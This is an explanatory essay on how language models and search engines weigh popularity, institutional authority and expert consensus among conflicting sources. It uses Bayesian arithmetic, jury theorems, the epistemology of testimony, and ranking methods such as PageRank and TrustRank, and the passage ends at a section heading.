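# Popularity, authority and consensus as competing signals for what a model should believe

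## What popularity, authority and consensus are, and how a model meets them

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large collection of documents. People ask these models factual questions, and many models now fetch web pages before they answer. Both the training documents and the web pages contain conflicting claims. Some process, designed or accidental, has to determine which claim the model repeats, and it can draw on three competing signals: popularity (how many sources make the claim), authority (which institution backs it) and consensus (whether the relevant experts agree).

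Popularity, authority and consensus can each favor a different answer. In an invented case, forty travel blogs give 1931 as the year a bridge opened, the city's official website gives 1932, and three historians who read the building records give 1933. All of them mean the first day of public traffic, so at most one of the years is right. What should a model answer when a user asks when the bridge opened?

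Most people would probably pick 1933, though the reason is less clear than it seems. The historians are experts, they agree with each other, and they have seen the records. If any one of those facts were missing, the case for 1933 would change. A lone blogger who had photographed the records would also have a decent case.

### What each signal measures

Popularity can mean the number of sources that make a claim, which for 1931 is forty. It can also mean the size of a source's audience, measured by its readers, its followers or the links that point to it. A single blog with two million readers is popular in the second sense but still counts as one source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on contradictory claims from invented sources and varied the two separately. Some trials changed a newspaper's circulation or an account's follower count, and others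 changed how many accounts made the claim. The paper also tested plain repetition, where the same claim appears again with no new independent source behind it. If thirty-nine of the bloggers copied the fortieth, the count of forty is mostly repetition.

Institutional authority is the standing that a source has from its office or organisation. The city's website has authority on the bridge because the city owns and maintains the bridge. Competence depends on what the source knows, such as whether the employee who typed "1932" knew anything about the 1930s. Sources with authority are often competent, because institutions hire knowledgeable people and correct their mistakes, but they are not competent on every question. The same website might be almost always right about whether the bridge will be shut tomorrow and no better than a guess about when it opened.

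Researchers also blur these distinctions. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tests whether models can perceive authority, starting from the idea that people put more trust in sources known for their expertise. For 10,000 web domains, it measures authority by PageRank, a score that rises when other well-linked pages link to a page. For 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, it counts how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page on each. Both are measures of prominence, and it is hard to see how a song's fame, for example, would make it an authority on anything.

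Expert consensus is broad agreement among the people competent to judge a claim. A poll in which 70% of residents chose 1931 would show only public agreement, unless the residents had some way of knowing. Consensus depends on the share of competent people who agree, so three historians can be a consensus if only three people have ever studied the bridge. It is hard to say who is competent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defined an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and has the skill to answer new questions in it. He distinguished such people from reputational experts, whom people widely believe to be experts, rightly or not, but an outsider sees only the reputation.

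Authority and consensus can overlap. Goldman treats a degree or professional licence as a form of agreement among experts, because the people who award it are vouching that the holder has mastered what they regard as the basics. A professor's title is therefore both an office and a summary of other experts' opinion.

### Evidence and track record

Goldman's paper is about how a layperson could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence about the two: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Two of these should be distinguished from popularity, authority and consensus.

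The arguments can lead to direct evidence, which bears on the claim no matter who presents it. For the bridge, that is the inspector's certificate or a dated photograph of the first cars. Someone who can read the certificate no longer has to care much who found it. Laypeople often cannot follow the evidence, so they rely on signals instead.

Track record is how often a source has been right on claims that people could check. Goldman's example is a prediction that the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130. Only a specialist can assess the prediction now, but anyone there will be able to check it on the day. A forecaster whose predictions keep passing such checks earns trust from people who know no astronomy. Track record is separate from official standing, so an obscure hobbyist can have a much better record on dates than a city's official website. Estimating such records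 for thousands of sources is a separate problem.

Models do not reliably distinguish sound evidence from claims that only look like evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, the dissenting source described a sensible method but reported an impossible margin of error, spanning 0.06 percentage points from a sample of 2,400. When shown that claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models caught the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the thread, with the source standing alone against the others, the impossible figures added about 74% as much influence as valid figures did. One model wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspicious, then gave the source significant weight anyway. Nonsensical methods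 earned almost no influence, so the models were responding to whether the method sounded right and hardly at all to whether the numbers were possible.

### Where source weights enter a model

A source's weight is how much its claims change a model's answer. This weight builds up at several points rather than being held in a single setting inside the model, and at most of those points nobody is considering bridges specifically.

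Developers start weighting sources when they choose the training text. They commonly run a quality filter, a small program that scores every document, and discard whatever falls below a threshold. They may also include some collections, often Wikipedia, several times. A rambling travel blog may fail the filter, and the historians' paper may sit in an archive that no one scanned. In either case, the source gets zero weight.

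The model then goes through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the collected text. If that text contains "the bridge opened in 1931" forty times and "the bridge opened in 1933" three times, the model gets more practice at producing 1931. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by asking 32 models to answer, from memory, 1,094 questions on which real sources differ. For example, some pages date Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910 and others to 27 August. The best model recalled both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on nearly all the rest. Models recalled only the dominant version more often when the counts of supporting documents were more lopsided. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues had to count documents in a public collection, and the link is therefore a correlation.

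After pretraining, developers train the model further on human ratings of its answers or on written guidance. This can teach the model to rely on certain kinds of source, whether or not the developers intend it. In the training sequences that Pradhan and Goley examined, this stage made the models rely more on rigorous-sounding prose but didn't teach them to check the numbers. There is a separate dispute about who has the right to write the guidance.

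The remaining two points come after training, in systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents and places them in the model's input. A search component ranks pages and passes on perhaps ten. A page that isn't passed on has no influence, however good it is. Developers can also filter by source at this point. Yao and colleagues had models score pages for authority and keep only the top ones, which improved the answers to 120 yes-or-no questions on topics such as medicine and current affairs. This is decent evidence that even a crude measure of authority can help, at least where well-linked sites tend to be right.

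Schuster and colleagues found that when two claims contradicted each other, models generally favoured those from government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. However, *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models could say which sources were better and still fail to act on it. When given one untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, and told to ignore sources of that kind, every model tested repeated the document's claims more than 35% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering did better. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. Ranking may therefore affect both which pages a model receives and which of them it favours.

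### Knowledge conflicts

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between retrieved documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also includes contradictions within what the model learned, and sorts conflicts by where the two sides come from. If the model learned 1931 in training and then retrieves the city's page, the context conflicts with its memory. If it retrieves both the city's page and the historians' paper, the conflict is within the context. If it answers 1931 to one phrasing of the question and 1933 to another, the conflict is within its memory, usually because the training text was inconsistent.

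No blanket rule such as "trust the page over memory" works in every case. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives two examples. A model trained before the summer of 2026 has learned that Argentina are football's world champions, and it should update that belief if a page reports that Spain won the 2026 final. But it should not change its belief about the capital of Poland because a page says it is London. The two conflicts have the same form, so the model can tell them apart only by judging the source or the claim.

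Models also have no stable rule for weighing memory against supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues found that, across 31 models, larger ones tended to rely more on memory. Later training pushed one family of models towards the supplied text and another towards memory, and rewording the question could shift the balance by tens of percentage points.

Some contradictions are only apparent. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* lists six types, only one of which is misinformation; others arise from changes over time, different levels of detail, or ambiguous words. If the bloggers had meant the ribbon-cutting and the city had meant the first traffic, 1931 and 1932 could both be correct, and it would be a mistake to choose between them. The bridge example explicitly rules this out, but real questions rarely do.

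### One report in Bayes' rule

How far should a single report move a belief? Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which Goldman also uses to analyse what an expert's opinion is worth. Suppose the city's website answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bridge opened in 1932, correctly 80% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. The chance that the site confirms the 1932 opening is then 0.8 if the bridge did open that year and 0.2 if it did not. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives 4, so the site's confirmation multiplies the odds that the bridge opened in 1932 by 4.

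The reader's final belief depends on their starting belief. Even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A reader who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, ends at 4 to 9, which is about 31%, so the claim is still more likely false than true even though the source is equally good. A source that is right half the time has a multiplier of 1 and should not change the reader's belief. One that is right 99% of the time has a multiplier of 99.

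The condition "whichever way the truth lies" matters. A source that answers yes to everything will be right 80% of the time if 80% of the claims put to it are true, but its multiplier is still 1 because it would have said yes either way. The form of the question matters too. A source asked for a year can give many different wrong answers. If its 20% of errors are spread evenly over ten wrong years, the chance that it says 1932 by mistake is only 0.02, and the multiplier rises to 40. If the errors are concentrated on one plausible year, such as a date carved into the foundation stone, a report of that year is much weaker evidence.

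Relying on any of the three signals means assuming something about the size of the multiplier. Someone who relies on authority gives the city's statement a bigger multiplier than a blogger's, and someone who relies on expert consensus gives agreement among competent people a bigger one still. Popularity in the audience sense implies that the multiplier grows with readership. In the counting sense, it implies that forty blogs together move the odds much further than one, but whether they do depends on whether they copied each other.

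Philosophers who study testimony, or reliance on other people's reports, disagree about whether to trust a source they know nothing about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, reductionists in the tradition of David Hume require independent reasons to think a speaker trustworthy, while anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, accept a report unless there are reasons for doubt. Loosely, in terms of odds, they disagree about whether a stranger's multiplier starts at 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, or somewhere above it. Goldman points out that neither default helps when two strangers contradict each other, because nobody can accept both reports. To choose between them, the listener has to learn something about the speakers or about what others think.

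### Why the weights are partly a matter of value

Multipliers seem to be facts about how often sources err, and measuring them all would leave less to argue about. But nobody has measured, for example, how accurate forty travel blogs are about the opening dates of bridges. Developers instead use general policies that cover many sources and topics at once, and each policy leads to its own characteristic mistakes.

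If a model relies heavily on counts, whoever publishes the most pages can determine its answer, and it fails people who are outnumbered online. If it gives heavy weight to official sources, it repeats their errors to every user who asks, which most harms people in dispute with those sources. Schuster and colleagues regard institutional trust as generally good, but warn that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view that drowns them out. They conclude that no perfect ranking of sources exists independent of context. Experts have a different kind of blind spot, since a field can neglect a question for decades and so harm the people living with it.

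Suppose two sets of weights each get 95 out of 100 questions right. One set's five errors are about opening dates, while the other's are all about whether the tap water is safe in a district where residents complained and the water company denied there was a problem. Hardly anyone would call the two sets equally good, even though they are equally accurate.

Value judgments also matter after the probabilities are agreed. Suppose everyone accepts an 80% probability that the year is 1933. The model could state the year without qualification, mention that the city gives 1932, or decline to answer. The right choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be compared with an unhelpful one. An 80% probability is enough for a pub quiz, but an engineer who needs the date to work out how long the steel has carried traffic would want to know about the disagreement.

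## When agreement among many sources is evidence

Forty blogs that say a bridge opened in 1931 could be overwhelming evidence or almost none, depending on whether they got the date independently. If each blog is treated as answering yes or no to whether the bridge opened in 1931, and is right 60% of the time whichever answer is true, one "yes" multiplies the odds of 1931 by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the blogs are independent, so that one blog's error makes another's no more likely, forty yeses multiply the odds by 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. The forty together multiply the odds by only 1.5 if thirty-nine of the bloggers copied the fortieth without checking.

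### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set out conditions under which a larger group is more likely to be right. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If all voters have the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, which cannot tie) and approaches 100%.

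If each voter is independently right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. A small group can easily have a wrong majority by chance, but in a larger group the share of correct votes tends to be closer to 60%, so a wrong majority is less likely. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and 2% with 101. So on a question where most people hold the same misconception, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

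Equal ability matters too. A specialist who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a three-person vote with two people who are right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 79% of the time. Giving the specialist's vote more weight would fix this. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), call unequal ability the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. They also doubt that huge crowds are nearly certain to be right, and suggest that a proof of their infallibility may be a reason to doubt its premises.

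### Copies and effective numbers

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the same morning newspaper to assure himself that a story in it is true. The extra copies add no evidence because they would match the first even if the story were false.

Most sources on the web are neither perfect copies nor fully independent. Two bloggers may have used the same guidebook, although one of them also asked a retired bridge engineer. A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of what such partly overlapping sources are worth. Suppose *n* sources each estimate a number, their errors all have the same variance (a measure of spread), and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is then the variance of a single source multiplied by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. With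 independent sources, the multiplying factor would be just 1 ÷ *n*. Matching the two gives the number of independent sources that would do equally well:

effective number of sources = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Forty blogs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 40 ÷ 20.5, or about 2, independent sources. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the forty to about 8. The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation, so even four thousand blogs at a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two. One more source of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the blogs', would add about half as much evidence as all the blogs together. A different kind of source is therefore usually more useful than more sources of the same kind.

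The formula is only an approximation for yes-or-no claims, and *r* is hard to find. It can't be worked out from agreement alone, because two good sources will often agree when both are right. A shared unusual mistake is a much better sign of copying.

### Goldman's argument

Goldman used Bayes' rule to argue that the number of people who hold a belief can be worthless as evidence. He imagined a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. If a listener already knows that the guru believes a claim, learning that a follower believes it too should not change the listener's odds that the claim is true, because the follower would believe it whether or not it was true.

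Goldman's first premise is Bayes' rule itself, with the fact that both people believe the claim as the evidence. His next step follows from the rules of probability, which allow the listener to split the likelihood ratio in two:

multiplier for both = multiplier for the guru × (chance that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true ÷ chance that the follower agrees with the guru if it is false)

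A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction in brackets is 1 ÷ 1, and the multiplier for both people is the same as for the guru alone. Adding more blind followers doesn't change it. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but they add no evidence.

A follower can repeat only some of the guru's opinions and still add no evidence. Someone who repeats 40% of them, with no tendency to pick the true ones, contributes a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. If she would accept 90% of the guru's true claims but only 60% of the false ones, because she sometimes notices errors, her agreement multiplies the odds that a claim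 is true by a further 1.5.

Goldman describes two ways that a second person's agreement can add evidence. She may have reached the belief separately, as another eyewitness or through another experiment. Or she may have listened to the first person's reasons, looked for problems that the first person missed, and found that the reasons held up. He thinks laypeople can often expect some such independence among scientists. When experts are divided, however, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. For example, he thinks evolutionary scientists would still deserve more trust than creationists if the creationists outnumbered them.

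### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting how many people hold a view is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. According to Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady thinks Goldman wrongly assumes that a listener's probabilities stay fixed when the listener learns about someone who repeats an expert's opinion. People who repeat a weather forecast may be bad at meteorology but good at judging meteorologists, so their decision to trust a forecaster is evidence about the forecaster.

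In an invented example, a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). The forecaster says tomorrow will be cold, which multiplies the odds of a cold day by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. A neighbour then repeats the forecast. She knows nothing about weather, but she repeats good forecasters 80% of the time and useless ones 40% of the time. Her agreement raises the multiplier to 0.46 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.3. More neighbours who each judged the forecaster for themselves would raise it further, but never past 9, the multiplier for a forecaster known to be good.

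Goldman's formula gives the same figures once it includes the listener's doubts about the forecaster, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Followers don't make a source more reliable, but they can be evidence that it is reliable, provided they chose it with some care. A neighbour who is equally likely to repeat any forecaster, good or bad, adds no evidence.

Coady extends the argument to rumours. He argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because each person who hears it decides whether it is plausible enough to pass on. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts his point about judging experts but not the one about rumours. People in a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible. Alexandra's example is the blood libel against Jews in medieval Europe, which spread widely because it fitted what people already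 believed. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Alexandra points out that workers often have a stake in getting the facts right, that some of them have relevant information, and that they know which colleagues are unreliable. These conditions mostly don't hold for travel bloggers who repeat a bridge's date.

Jennifer Lackey has defended dependent opinions on different grounds. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her position with a logic exam in which a cheating student looks at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's answer can still count, depending on how he copied it. If he double-checked Beth's answer, he might have noticed a mistake, so the answer has passed a test that Anna's has not. Even if he only made sure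 that Beth was good at logic, he has supplied some evidence about Beth. If he would have copied anything, Lackey agrees that his answer is worthless, but she attributes this to his irrationality, which means he was never the equal of the other two. In her view, no special rule about dependence is needed to dismiss him.

Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Dawn can tell the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions of other people can do it from the way the chicken struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. A bystander who knows all this should count the millions as one source and consider the two answers equally likely, because one of two equally good methods has failed and nothing indicates which.

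Barnett therefore proposes that an opinion adds nothing if an observer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. This test excludes the guru's followers and all but one of the people watching the strut. The careful version of Chad can still count, because nobody could be sure in advance that he would approve of Beth's answer. I find this the most useful of the three tests for documents.

 

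A reader who already knows that a website republishes a news agency's stories, for example, learns nothing from finding one there.

### Shared causes

The people watching the strut never influenced each other, but their errors coincided because they used the same method. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warn against assuming that people who don't affect each other are statistically independent. Shared witness reports, concepts and methods can push people's judgments the same way, and so can a hot or noisy room.

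Suppose all forty bloggers visited the bridge separately and read "1931" on its foundation stone, which the builders laid two years before the opening. They would all have the wrong opening year, even though none of them copied it from another blogger.

One response is to take what the stone says as given. Any remaining errors, such as misreading a digit, may well be independent. But if the stone is misleading, people who rely on it are no longer right more than half the time, which undermines Condorcet's other assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a basic tension, in which accounting for more shared causes makes independence more believable but makes it less believable that voters always do better than chance.

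Their own version of the theorem makes a weaker assumption. Voters may be more likely to be wrong than right in some circumstances, as long as equally favourable circumstances are at least as common. For example, circumstances that give each voter a 60% chance of being right must be at least as common as those that give a 40% chance. Larger groups are still more reliable under this assumption, but only up to a limit, which is the probability that the circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If foundation stones pointed to the right year for 85% of bridges and the wrong one for the rest, even an unlimited number of people reading them would be right only 85% of the time.

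### Surprisingly popular answers

A majority can also outvote the people who know the answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large, historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because the two groups were about equally confident.

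The researchers solved this by also asking respondents to predict how others would answer, then choosing whichever answer was more common than predicted. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and even those who said no expected most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share fell short of it, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. When the researchers asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, the method gave the same answer as the majority.

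To see the reasoning behind it, suppose that 90% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Respondents know these percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If 60% answer yes, that is fewer than predicted, so the correct answer is no even though it lost the vote.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. Its advantage over choosing the answer with the highest average confidence was similar in size but not statistically significant.

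The art prices show why majorities can go wrong even among professionals. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that same knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular method compensated by accepting a high price when about 25% of the panel voted for it.

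Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't make up for missing or misleading evidence. If people can't predict each other's answers and guess an even split, the result moves back towards the majority answer. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also predict dishonestly low support for it, although a scoring system that rewards honesty can discourage this.

The theory also assumes that respondents share the same background knowledge, and the method can select a fringe belief when they don't. Suppose that 15% of respondents believe the moon landings were staged and expect 20% of people to agree, while everyone else expects only 2% to agree. Because the actual figure of 15% exceeds the average prediction of 4.7%, the method selects the answer that the landings were staged. The method is also hard to apply to web pages, because a blogger who dates a bridge to 1931 rarely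 predicts what other bloggers will say.

### Repetition and belief in people

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have encountered it before, even if no new source supports it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported it in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (1977). They had college students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the others were new each time. The students' ratings of the repeated statements, true and false alike, rose over the sessions, while their ratings of new statements did not.

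A common explanation for why people believe repeated statements is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for truth. Relying on repetition can be reasonable if speakers check what they repeat, because true statements will then tend to come up more often than false ones. It fails when one person or company can pay for the repetition.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to participants who showed on a separate test that they knew the right answer. One of the false statements called the pleated skirt worn by Scots a "sari".

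The effect is fairly small, though, and it fades. In *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021), Emma Henderson and colleagues tested 567 people after gaps ranging from a few minutes to a month. On a seven-point scale, repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14, and the difference shrank as the gap grew. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Nadia Brashier and colleagues found that when participants had to judge a statement's accuracy the first time they saw it, repetition no longer made them more likely to believe falsehoods they knew enough to reject.

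## How search engines ranked pages by links, clicks and raters

Search engines had to choose among conflicting pages long before language models did. A search for the bridge's opening year could match thousands of pages, and most people look at only the first few, so the order of the results largely determines which year they see. A model that fetches web pages before it answers depends on a similar ranking.

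Early search engines ranked pages mostly by the words on them. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page complained that this often produced junk. One popular engine's top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke-of-the-day page, and some companies already specialised in manipulating rankings for profit. Brin and Page's prototype, Google, covered 24 million pages. It still counted words, but repeating a word beyond a certain number of times did not raise a page's score. It combined this word score with PageRank, which it calculated from the links between pages.

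### PageRank

Brin and Page explained PageRank with an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and keeps clicking links without going back. Now and then the surfer gets bored and jumps to another random page. A page's PageRank is the chance of finding the surfer there after a long time.

Suppose the web has *N* pages, and pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A. Let C(T) be the number of links on page T, and let *d* be the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. Then:

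PR(A) = (1 − *d*) ÷ *N* + *d* × (PR(T₁) ÷ C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ) ÷ C(Tₙ))

The first term is A's share of the random jumps, which is the same for every page. The second term is what A receives through links, since each linking page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. (Brin and Page printed the first term without dividing by *N*. The scores then add up to the number of pages instead of to 1, but the pages stay in the same order.)

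Consider a web of three pages, where A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page gets 0.15 ÷ 3, or 0.05, from the random jumps, so the three scores must satisfy:

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C

B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A ÷ 2

C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A ÷ 2 + B)

A computer can solve these equations by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. If every page starts at 0.333, one round of the formula gives A 0.333, B 0.192 and C 0.475. A second round gives A 0.454, B 0.192 and C 0.355. The changes get smaller with each round until the scores settle at A 0.388, B 0.215 and C 0.397.

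Pages A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as high. A's link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A, while B's comes from A, which splits its score between two pages. So PageRank measures popularity by links and gives more weight to links from popular pages.

Brin and Page thought that a page with just one link from the homepage of Yahoo, then a leading web directory, was generally worth a look, because Yahoo probably wouldn't link to a bad page. Coady makes a similar argument about followers who choose whom to follow.

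PageRank ignores why someone made a link. A page that bloggers link to as a source gets the same credit as one they link to as a joke. Google's early results for "Bill Clinton" started with White House pages but also included "President Bill Clinton - The Dark Side" and "$3 Bill Clinton". Links also aren't always independent. A blogger who finds a page through a search engine and then links to it raises the score that helped the blogger find it.

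### Hubs and authorities

A page can have many links and still be irrelevant to a search. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (1999), Kleinberg called such pages "universally popular". When he collected pages related to "java" and ranked them by incoming links, the top results included two good sites about the programming language, but also Amazon's bookshop and advertisements for Caribbean holidays.

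Counting words was not enough to rank pages well. More than a million pages mentioned Harvard, and the university's homepage did not use the name most often. Kleinberg also saw no reason to expect Honda's homepage to contain the phrase "automobile manufacturers".

His solution started with the top 200 results from an ordinary text search. He added the pages those results linked to, and up to 50 pages that linked to each result, which usually gave him between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. He then gave every page an authority score and a hub score. A page's authority score is the sum of the hub scores of the pages that link to it. Its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the pages it links to, so a good hub is like a well-chosen reading list. Because each score depends on the other, the computer starts with equal scores, then repeatedly updates both kinds in turn and rescales them until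 they barely change.

In an invented example, two lists of bridge-history sites each link to both the city archive and a bridge museum, while three travel pages link only to the same hotel. The first authority scores are link counts, 2 each for the archive and the museum and 3 for the hotel. Each history list then gets a hub score of 2 + 2 = 4, and each travel page gets 3. In the second round, the archive and the museum score 4 + 4 = 8 each, and the hotel scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. In the third, the archive and the museum score 32 each and the hotel scores 27. These figures leave out the rescaling, which doesn't affect the order. The archive and the museum overtake the hotel because the same lists link to both of them.

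Kleinberg also tried to remove links that carried little independent judgement. He ignored links between pages on the same site, which mostly help visitors navigate. He suggested counting links from only about four to eight pages on any one site towards another page's score, but he didn't apply this limit in his experiments. Both rules are crude ways to avoid counting one source many times.

Kleinberg treated each link as a person's judgement that the linked page deserves some authority, so his "authorities" are the pages popular with people who make lists on a topic. A page can be an authority even if its writer has no official position and no knowledge of the subject. If the people making the lists know the subject well, the result may come close to expert consensus. If most of the lists come from people who believe the same myth, the pages that promote it will probably get the highest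 authority scores.

### Link spam and TrustRank

Once links affected rankings, people had a reason to manufacture them. Even a page that nobody links to gets its share of PageRank's random jumps, and it passes on 85% of that share through its links. If someone creates 1,000 such pages, each with a single link to the same target, the target's score becomes 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times what it would be with no incoming links. PageRank treats the thousand links as separate recommendations, even though one person made them all.

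*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed a way to spread trust from sites that a person had checked. The method assumes that good pages rarely link to spam. It uses almost the same formula as PageRank, but the bored surfer always jumps to one of the checked sites instead of a random page. Trust spreads from those sites along links, splitting among the links on each page and shrinking by 15% at each step. Even a thousand spam pages have no trust to pass on unless a chain of links from a checked site reaches them.

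Spammers can get good pages to link to bad ones, for example by posting links on open message boards or by copying useful documents so that honest people will link to those copies. In the researchers' example of seven web pages, a bad page that had gained a link from a good page by deception got a trust score of 0.13, slightly above the 0.12 of one good page.

Brin and Page had already suggested having the surfer jump to a chosen page or group of pages, which they thought could make the rankings almost impossible to manipulate. The chosen pages could be a user's own bookmarks, which would let users pick their own trusted sources.

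Gyöngyi and colleagues chose their trusted sites from 31 million in the AltaVista search engine. They first took the 25,000 whose links led most widely across the web. Many of these were spam, so they kept only the roughly 7,900 that appeared in a major web directory. One of the researchers then inspected the top 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. Each had to be free of spam and run by an identifiable institution, such as a government body, a university or a company. The researchers expected sites like these to stay good for longer.

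TrustRank added human judgement to a ranking that PageRank had based on links, and that judgement favoured institutional authority. An obscure hobbyist who was reliably right about bridge dates could earn trust only if a trusted site, or a site connected to one, linked to the hobbyist's page. More than a third of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and TrustRank gave such sites a score of zero unless someone selected them by hand.

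TrustRank reduced spam near the top. The researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups from highest to lowest PageRank and checked a sample from each. In the second-highest group, almost 20% of the usable sample was spam. When they used TrustRank to fill groups of the same sizes, the top five groups contained almost no spam. The researcher who chose the trusted sites also judged the test sample, which the team acknowledged could bias the results. He also could not evaluate 43 of the 1,000 sampled sites, mainly East Asian ones for which he had no English translation.

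For this purpose, a site counted as good if it wasn't designed to deceive search engines. The city's website would easily qualify even though it gives the wrong year for the bridge. Google researchers later tried to score sites by the accuracy of their factual claims, in a project called Knowledge-Based Trust.

### Clicks

Links reflect only the choices of people who make web pages, whereas anyone who searches can click on a result. Brin and Page wanted to study how people used search engines, but said the data was hard to get because companies considered it commercially valuable.

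The US government's antitrust case against Google showed how valuable click data was. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His opinion described Navboost, a system that helps rank results using records of what people clicked in earlier searches. Mehta found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some of its data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors.

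Clicks measure a page's popularity with searchers. They are good evidence of what people are looking for, such as whether someone who types "java" wants the language or the island. They are weaker evidence of truth, because people choose a result before reading the page, and even after reading it, someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened can't tell that the page has the wrong date. Clicks also depend on the existing ranking. Brin and Page noted that people were willing to look at only the first few tens of results, so a page in eightieth place will get few clicks however good it is.

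### Google's human raters

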